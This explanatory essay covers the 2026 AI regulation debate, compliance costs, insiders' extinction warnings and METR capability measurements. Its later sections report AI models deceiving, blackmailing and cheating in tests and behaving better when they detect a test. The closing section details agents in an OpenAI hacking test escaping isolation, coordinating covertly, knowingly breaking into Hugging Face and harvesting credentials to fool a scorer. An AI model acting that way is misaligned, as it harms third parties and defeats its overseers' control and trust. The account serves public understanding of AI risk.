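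Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading AI companies, said publicly that there was a "real need for a formal process". Others kept quiet for fear of provoking new restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). One adviser to several frontier labs said the companies were "walking on eggshells". In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

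The complaint also came from outside the industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they now needed. Khan has an obvious reason to prefer Biden's approach, but his explanation is plausible.

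Executives who want written rules may still want light ones. Even a light rule can give a company a published threshold and a fixed deadline to plan around, and grounds to challenge a decision in court if officials ignore them. Not everyone changed their mind, either. At the San Francisco events in October, shortly after the White House accord, investors and founders were again praising the government for staying out of their way.

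## How strong are the arguments for lighter rules?

People who profit from an argument may still be right, so the case for lighter rules should be judged on its merits. Five arguments are most common: strict rules would let China take the lead in AI, compliance is expensive and favors large companies, differing state laws divide the market, early rules regulate the wrong things, and existing liability law is enough. Most of these arguments support easing rules for small firms more than they support leaving frontier developers without oversight.

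### The race with China

President Trump is the best-known proponent of the first argument. He answered the September calls for slower AI development with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). The best version of the argument is that AI may determine which country is strongest and Chinese developers are close behind, so a rule that slowed only American companies would let the Chinese catch up. Companies that American officials cannot inspect would then build the dangerous models anyway.

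American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The gap may have narrowed since then. When the Chinese company Moonshot showed its Kimi K3 model in July, DW described China as lagging by "just a few months". Another Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January.

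These figures are easy to misread. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap usually means how long ago American companies had a model as good as China's best one today. How long China will need to match today's best American model is a forecast that depends on chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 15 days does not delay a release, but a 30-day government review could. If it delayed every American release by the full 30 days, the public lead would shrink from about seven months to six. It would not shrink further, because developers would keep working on their next models during each review.

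The delays would add up only if the review slowed research itself, as the White House framework's reported limits on internal use might. If a company built a new model every 90 days and needed each one to start work on the next, a 30-day ban on internal use would stretch the cycle to 120 days. After a year, the company would be three months behind where it would have been. This is a worst case, since staff could keep using the previous model, but it suggests that limits on internal use could reduce the lead far more than tests or reports would.

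Compliance costs are small for a frontier developer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest duties then proposed for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so its estimate may be low, but even three times the upper figure would be about 4%. American companies also have far more private money to spend than Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this leaves out Chinese state funding.

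A thief who copied a model's weights could give a rival in a day what would otherwise take months to build, so a duty to report such thefts would help a country keep its lead in AI. China itself requires security assessments for public chatbots. The argument that rules would let China catch up is therefore weak against testing and reporting requirements, but it has some force against a slow licensing system.

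### What compliance costs

In March 2026 Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, wrote in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a 50-person company making an AI tool for a regulated industry could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 under the EU's AI Act, and up to €150,000 a year afterward. A large company can spread these costs over many more sales, so strict rules may protect it from smaller competitors. This is one reason to be suspicious when big developers ask for rules. Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are asking for them, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

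*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills credits the European Commission but names no document, so the origin of the range is uncertain. The range still supports the point about company size. At the upper figure, one system would cost about 2% of yearly turnover for a firm with a turnover of €2 million, and about 0.002% for a firm with €2 billion.

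The range covers only systems that already fall under product-safety and quality-management rules, and Mills notes that others cost more. Setting up a quality management system can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. The Commission left this cost out of its 2021 impact assessment. Its staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that most companies that make AI systems already had such procedures. That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a start-up whose software sorts CVs. Even existing procedures may not be enough. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argued during the negotiations over the 2026 amendment that the quality rules in machinery law are not equivalent to those in the AI Act.

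The 2021 figures are based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated how much time each duty would take and what that time would cost. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for qualified staff and that the estimate left out indirect costs, such as small firms deciding not to invest in AI.

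Critics of the law have exaggerated in the other direction. In 2026, the headline on Bonefeld-Dahl's article still used the total from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS (2021), the think tank behind the Commission's study, replied that Mueller had apparently applied its highest cost estimate to all investment in AI. The law's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of AI systems. A tenth of €31 billion over five years is about €620 million a year, close to the Commission's maximum of €600 million, so most of the disagreement was about how many systems the law would cover.

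The European Commission's case for the 2026 delay also has weaknesses. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that missing technical standards would raise compliance costs by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year. The 34% figure comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply the AI Act early. One can reproduce it by taking the midpoint of each answer range and counting the 40% of respondents who gave no number as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57%. The published percentages are consistent with only 15 or 30 respondents, so neither average is reliable.

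The Commission expected its whole proposal to save €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three-quarters of this came from no longer making companies ensure that their staff understood AI, which the Commission assumed would save €1,000 at each of 222,750 companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted only savings. For example, the Commission counted the €148,500 a year in total that it expected companies to save by no longer publicly registering systems they consider exempt, but not the extra work for the authorities that would have to find those systems.

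Small firms have trouble with the AI Act, though money may not be the largest part of it. When the Commission asked them about their difficulties, 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope, 18% named access to standards or guidance, and 12% named limited resources. Clearer rules and a simplified procedure would help these firms without exempting other companies.

This does little to support lighter rules for frontier developers. The American state laws impose their fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company just above that threshold would spend about 0.13% of one year's revenue if it paid Bonefeld-Dahl's highest figure for initial costs.

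### Does regulation reduce innovation?

Rules can also discourage people from starting companies or launching products, a harm that compliance budgets don't include. Economists have tested for this effect using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. In the first version of their study, from 2018, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. That version covered only a few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

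Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The study mainly compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store may explain part of the drop. Its estimate of the loss to consumers also leaves out the value of better privacy.

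The best evidence that rules favor large companies comes from Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), who tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, the effect had disappeared except among advertising suppliers.

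Exempting small firms from rules can itself discourage innovation. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023) studied French labor rules that apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. Firms just below that size innovated less, apparently to avoid growing past it. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5.4%, though the loss was in small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

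These studies are strong evidence that regulation has economic costs, but weaker evidence about the effects of regulating frontier models. The GDPR affects almost every company that handles personal data, and it restricts how they use data their products need. A duty to test and report applies to only a handful of very large developers and doesn't restrict what they build. The frontier laws are also too recent for anyone to have measured their long-term effects.

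### The Draghi report

The most influential text in the European debate is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the European Commission's request and published in September 2024. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble the large datasets that AI needs. He also noted that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

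Draghi blamed regulation, but also scarce venture capital, expensive energy and a market still divided along national lines. His report could not measure the effects of the AI Act, which had become law only weeks earlier and whose main duties had not yet started.

Some economists emphasize other causes. Clemens Fuest, Daniel Gros, Jean Tirole and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that European companies are stuck in a "middle technology trap", spending their research money on established industries such as cars. Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem blamed the high cost of dismissing workers in Europe, which makes failed projects expensive to abandon and so discourages companies from trying risky ones. Their complaint is also about regulation, but loosening the AI Act would not address it. The Jacques Delors Centre doubts that looser digital rules would mainly help European firms, because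 foreign companies dominate many of the affected markets.

Interviews support a narrower version of Draghi's complaint. Most companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) viewed the AI Act positively and saw the overlap between EU laws as a bigger obstacle than the Act itself.

### Many laws in one market

Trump's demand for one standard instead of 50 makes sense for ordinary software. A start-up that sells hiring tools nationwide may face a different definition of discrimination, notice requirement and deadline in each state, and its legal work grows with every new law even if none of them is strict.

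The three frontier safety laws are a poor example of the problem of differing rules, because they are so similar and exempt small start-ups from their most extensive duties. If the laws diverge later, a federal law with the same duties would solve the problem. Differences between rules justify a single rule, which the 2025 moratorium did not offer.

Europe's experience suggests that a single statute is not enough either. In the Commission's survey, 57% of companies expected trouble from the number of authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Others worried about products that fall under several laws. DigitalEurope (2026) asked for such products to go through one compliance procedure instead of two overlapping ones, and insisted that this was not a request for deregulation.

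### Rules that come too early

In September 2025 Draghi also called for a pause in the AI Act's next stage, which covers high-risk systems, until Europe better understood its drawbacks. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and companies then build their products around that guess, which makes a wrong guess hard to correct.

The AI Act's duty to train staff took effect in February 2025, and by November the Commission's staff had concluded that it did not achieve its aim and caused serious compliance concerns. EAIF (2025), an association of European AI companies, had asked for the duty to be removed or at least clearly explained. The Act's first draft also did not cover general-purpose models, which soon became the center of the debate. Computing thresholds can go out of date too, because developers keep finding ways to build stronger models with less computation.

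But delay has costs even for companies. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that firms that prepared for the original August 2026 deadline had already spent money and might now have to spend more.

The argument for waiting is strongest against rules that prescribe a particular method, such as how to measure accuracy when engineers have not settled on a test. It is weak against incident reporting and government testing, because officials use these to learn what a good rule would look like. If officials wait until they understand frontier models but have no right to inspect them, they will depend on what companies choose to reveal.

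### Are the courts enough?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long argued that governments should rely first on existing law, including product recalls, consumer protection and lawsuits, and fill only the gaps that appear. The advantages of this approach are that a company that harms nobody pays little, officials do not have to predict how the technology will develop, and the threat of damages gives every developer a reason to be careful.

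But suing over AI is difficult. Victims usually have to prove that someone did something wrong, according to the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence*. This is hard when even the developer cannot say why a model acted as it did. Renda and colleagues also found existing liability rules inadequate for AI. Europe has since fixed part of the problem. A new product liability law, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly includes software and makes it easier to prove a defect in complicated cases. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. The Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025.

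Lawsuits are least useful against the largest risks. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm so great that the company could never pay for it. He proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. Both would change existing law, so his work supports using liability to address AI risk, but it does not support the claim that current law is sufficient. A near miss that injures nobody may not lead to a lawsuit, and the public may then learn of it only if the developer is required to report it.

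### What the arguments justify

The arguments about cost and timing justify simpler paperwork for small firms and a delay where companies lack the standards they need to comply. EAIF asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months, and the EU's postponement of 12 to 16 months falls within that range. The argument about conflicting laws justifies replacing them with a common rule, but not overriding them without a replacement.

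Only the argument about China could justify having no oversight of frontier models, because if it is right, any lost time is dangerous in itself. But reports take almost no time, and a short test uses up at most a small part of the lead over China. The argument does support a firm deadline for government reviews, enough skilled staff to meet it, and caution about stopping companies from using their own models while they wait. It also counts against Senator Schiff's proposal to require approval before every release, unless the regulator could decide within weeks.

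## What dangers have insiders described?

Insiders have warned that AI could cause a disaster if people lose control of systems that improve themselves, or if attackers use AI to break into computers or make biological weapons. They also fear that AI will concentrate power in a few hands and eliminate jobs faster than workers can adapt. Many say competition makes all of these dangers more likely because it pushes companies to neglect safety.

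### Early warnings

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement, and *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) puts the number of signatories in the hundreds. The statement gave no probability or date and didn't explain how extinction might happen, which made it easy to sign but hard to argue with.

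A year later OpenAI lost both leaders of its "superalignment" team, which was studying how to control AI smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever left without criticizing the company. Jan Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase paddo (2026) recalls in *I Agree With Jacob*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

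### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

The warning that reached the most people came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, specializing in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, and accounts of how long he stayed range from six weeks to four months. He saw up close how quickly new models improve, but testing their safety was not his job.

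Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the industry was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year [2027] things could be out of control already". Ramkumar (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears*, adds that colleagues across the industry had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" to describe the approach of self-improving models.

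In posts quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he predicted superhuman AI systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He thinks companies are heading straight for models that can improve themselves to that level, and that competition with each other and with Chinese developers forces them to compromise on safety. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

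*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but complained that no company can safely build AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

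Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", meaning AI that surpasses people.

Hubinger also described the risk from current models as "low", according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Nearly all of his 10% therefore concerns models that nobody has built yet. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation, but it is still striking coming from the person responsible for the problem.

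According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

### How people could lose control

Amodei set out his fears in a long essay in January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It is about what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei compares this to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser would make of such a country. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

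Recursive self-improvement could cause it. By January AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei thought that within one or two years one generation of models might build the next on its own.

A disaster would require one of those models to act against people. Amodei says models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, so he rejects the argument that they cannot act against people because developers train them to do what people ask. He also rejects the opposite view, that training inevitably makes models seek power. In that view, gaining power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general and eventually take it from people. Amodei considers this a vague argument that its supporters mistake for proof. In his experience, models do not focus so narrowly on one goal, because they pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities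 from the text they learn from.

His own argument does not depend on a particular motive. He says training is hard to control and produces many kinds of strange behavior. Some will be persistent and some will be destructive, and in a sufficiently capable model the combination could threaten everyone. For example, a model might copy science fiction stories about AI rebelling, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that broke an instruction not to cheat then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the role of a bad person.

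Testing might miss such a fault because models can sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it. Using other AI systems as guards may not help much, because companies train their models in similar ways and the guards could share the fault. A model's lack of a body would offer little protection, since the model could operate robots or pay people to act for it.

This argument is least certain where it moves from strange behavior in a test to a model that could overpower humanity. Amodei acknowledges the uncertainty, calling the risk real but denying that theory alone can show it is inevitable or even probable.

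### What changed Amodei's mind

In January Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would keep going even if all the democracies held back. He thought democracies could slow down, but only slightly, if they denied China advanced chips.

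By September, Amodei had decided that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without instructions to do so, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

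When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thinks there is so much to study in current models that slowing down to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

These are good reasons to want a slowdown, but they do not answer the objection Amodei raised in January. A nearer danger makes extra time more valuable, but it does not make authoritarian governments more willing to cooperate. Amodei still treats their unwillingness as a serious obstacle, and he leaves global coordination to the last and hardest part of his plan.

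### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

AI could also do great harm while obeying its user perfectly. Amodei's main fear here is biological weapons. He argues that the people able to make one are mostly highly trained scientists with careers to lose, who rarely want to kill strangers, while people who want to kill many rarely have the skill or discipline. A model that guided an ordinary person through the work for weeks, correcting mistakes along the way, would remove this protection.

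Amodei says skeptics were never entirely right to reply that such information was already on the internet, because much of the practical know-how is not there. He adds that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that few violent people may have the patience for months of careful work, or want a weapon that could infect them too. He would therefore bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he notes that organized terrorists can be patient, and that with millions of users over several years, one attacker would be enough.

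Other defenses could stop an attacker who has a model's help. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Amodei supports making such checks compulsory, but cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Criminals and governments were already using AI for cyberattacks in January, but Amodei worried less about these attacks because they are less likely to kill people and he had some hope that defenders could keep up. Eight months later, his most specific forecast of disaster was the botnet. That scenario combines misuse and loss of control, because it would do the same damage as a criminal attack without anyone having ordered it.

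### Power in a few hands

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit. Swarms of armed drones could replace soldiers, and a model that reads everyone's messages could identify opponents before they organize. Personalized propaganda could change people's opinions over months or years, and another model could advise the ruler on strategy. Elected leaders could misuse the same tools, so he worries about weapons that need only a few "fingers on the button".

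This could also happen between countries. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country's advantage may keep growing until no other country can catch up. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a country, because its AI might be able to find an enemy's submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. Amodei admits that overcoming nuclear deterrence in this way may turn out to be impossible.

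He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centers. AI companies come fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. Their products could influence hundreds of millions of users, though they lack a state's legitimacy and much of what they would need to do is illegal. His ranking is consistent with the facts he gives about China, which has strong AI companies and an extensive surveillance system. It also suits Anthropic's interests, because the chip controls he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

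Great wealth could have a similar effect without force. Amodei calculates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of the American economy, and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, had already passed that share. AI could create fortunes in the trillions. Ordinary people have influence in a democracy partly because the economy needs their work, so they could lose some of that influence if AI does the work.

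### Jobs

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he did not think it was already doing so. Soon afterward, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

Workers have survived such changes before. Most Americans once worked on farms, until machines made farmers more productive and then replaced most of them. People moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei gives several reasons to expect a harder transition this time. AI is improving quickly, which leaves people little time to retrain. It also affects many occupations at once, so a junior lawyer who loses a job may find that finance and consulting are shrinking too. When users find a task that a model does badly, developers can often train the next model to do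 it better, which takes away work that would usually be left to people.

Economists answer this with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, it would pay to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the trouble of dealing with them could outweigh the benefit, and wages might be very low in any case. His reply assumes AI will be cheap and plentiful. If chips and electricity stay scarce, companies will have more reason to save AI for the most valuable work and keep hiring people for the rest.

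Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that more productive companies hire more people. This has often happened with past technologies. But Amodei claims that AI will also be able to do the new jobs, so past examples cannot show who is right.

### The pressure to cut corners

Coxon and Amodei both think competition makes the other dangers worse. Amodei gives the example of a filter that his company, Anthropic, runs to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the filter accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Everyone benefits if the filter prevents an attack, but only the company that runs it pays for it, so each company has a reason to drop its own.

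Companies competing to be first face the same problem with time. The Straits Times reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. This may well be true, but any company can make the same argument about its rivals, and none of them will pause if they all believe it.

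Companies do not always give in to the pressure. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. That suggests a company can accept a short delay after a serious scare, but it is little evidence of whether one could hold back for a year.

### Insiders who disagree

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is probably the best-known insider to reject the fear that AI will cause human extinction. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S." He argues that language models do not understand the physical world, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which people and other social animals evolved. He expects engineers to build safe goals into more advanced systems, much as they learned to make reliable jet engines.

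LeCun's point about evolution is a good reply to people who think any intelligent machine would want power. It works less well against Amodei, who fears an accident of training rather than an inborn drive. The summer's hacking incidents also showed that models can do damage in other people's computers with the understanding of the world they already have.

Other insiders worry more about who will control AI. In 2023 LeCun warned that if campaigns about extinction succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said the same year that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta should release its models openly so that power would not be concentrated in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful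 about which models it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

Amodei also fears concentrated power, so the two sides differ mainly on the remedy. Open models make it harder for one company or government to control AI. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, including those against biological weapons, and nobody can recall the copies. The case for releasing a model therefore gets weaker the more it could help an attacker. Both sides also have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Meta used open ones to compete with companies like Anthropic.

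### How likely, and how soon?

Worried insiders disagree widely about the odds. The table includes the estimates from Amodei and Musk that *On AI Doom* collects, along with Coxon's forecast and three others.

| Who | What could happen | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI (2024) | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% | No date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A "really, really bad outcome" | 25% | No date |
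| Elon Musk, xAI | Human extinction | 20% | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google (2024) | Human extinction | 10% to 20% | Within 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within 10 years |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic (2026) | AI is out of control | "Could" happen | By the end of 2027 |

These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei's 25% could include a permanent dictatorship that kills far fewer people than extinction would. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would mean at least 1% a year and Hinton's between about 0.4% and 0.7%, although their overall estimates seem to agree.

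Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. He describes risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. He argues that extinction makes the exposure enormous, but that more ordinary harms are far more likely. His objection applies to the 2023 statement and to bare percentages, but less to Amodei's essays, which describe the hazards in some detail. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, simply calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous".

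Amodei and Coxon differ in tone, but their timelines are similar. By Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, a swarm able to take over the internet could emerge between March and September 2027, a few months before Coxon's date. Neither claims that a disaster is certain by then. But if they are right about the timing, the first compulsory audits in Illinois, due in 2028, would come too late to prevent one.

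## Should the insiders' warnings be believed?

The insiders' evidence needs to be assessed separately from their motives, because a warning can be true even if its author profits from it, and badly wrong even if its author is sincere. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the claim that AI models can do damage that nobody told them to do, and that their developers may not notice for days. It gives much weaker support to the claim that people will soon lose control of AI altogether.

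### How quickly are models improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that growth continued, by November 2027 models would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

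The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

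METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, that a computer can score the results, and that the human times come from skilled people new to the project. Most real work is messier, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though METR rated the newest models narrowly above its bar for the task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models using automatic checks.

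The time horizons are good evidence that models are rapidly getting better at skills useful for hacking and AI research. They do not measure what a model will try to do, or whether people could stop it.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This supports Amodei's claim in September that AI was helping to build its successors much faster.

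Data from OpenAI are less dramatic. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Forecasts based on METR's chart imply 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. The comparison has problems, because some of OpenAI's real tasks may have been impossible and Anthropic's models may be further ahead. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast of what models will do at work.

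Even a company that automated all its research would not necessarily improve its models faster and faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup shows that a shortage of chips for experiments has not yet held companies back much, though the shortage could still do so later.

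### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead found ways to leave each other messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated as outsiders. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

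The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found their answers by cheating, but they thought the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. But the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't help them.

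This evidence of the agents' capability is hard to dismiss. Over several days they divided up the work, shared discoveries and exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Their intentions are harder to judge. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and still went ahead. Some also abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group, which resembles what people who expect AI to seek power have predicted. But the agents' deception was mostly aimed at the scorer, and the investigators found few attempts to deceive people.

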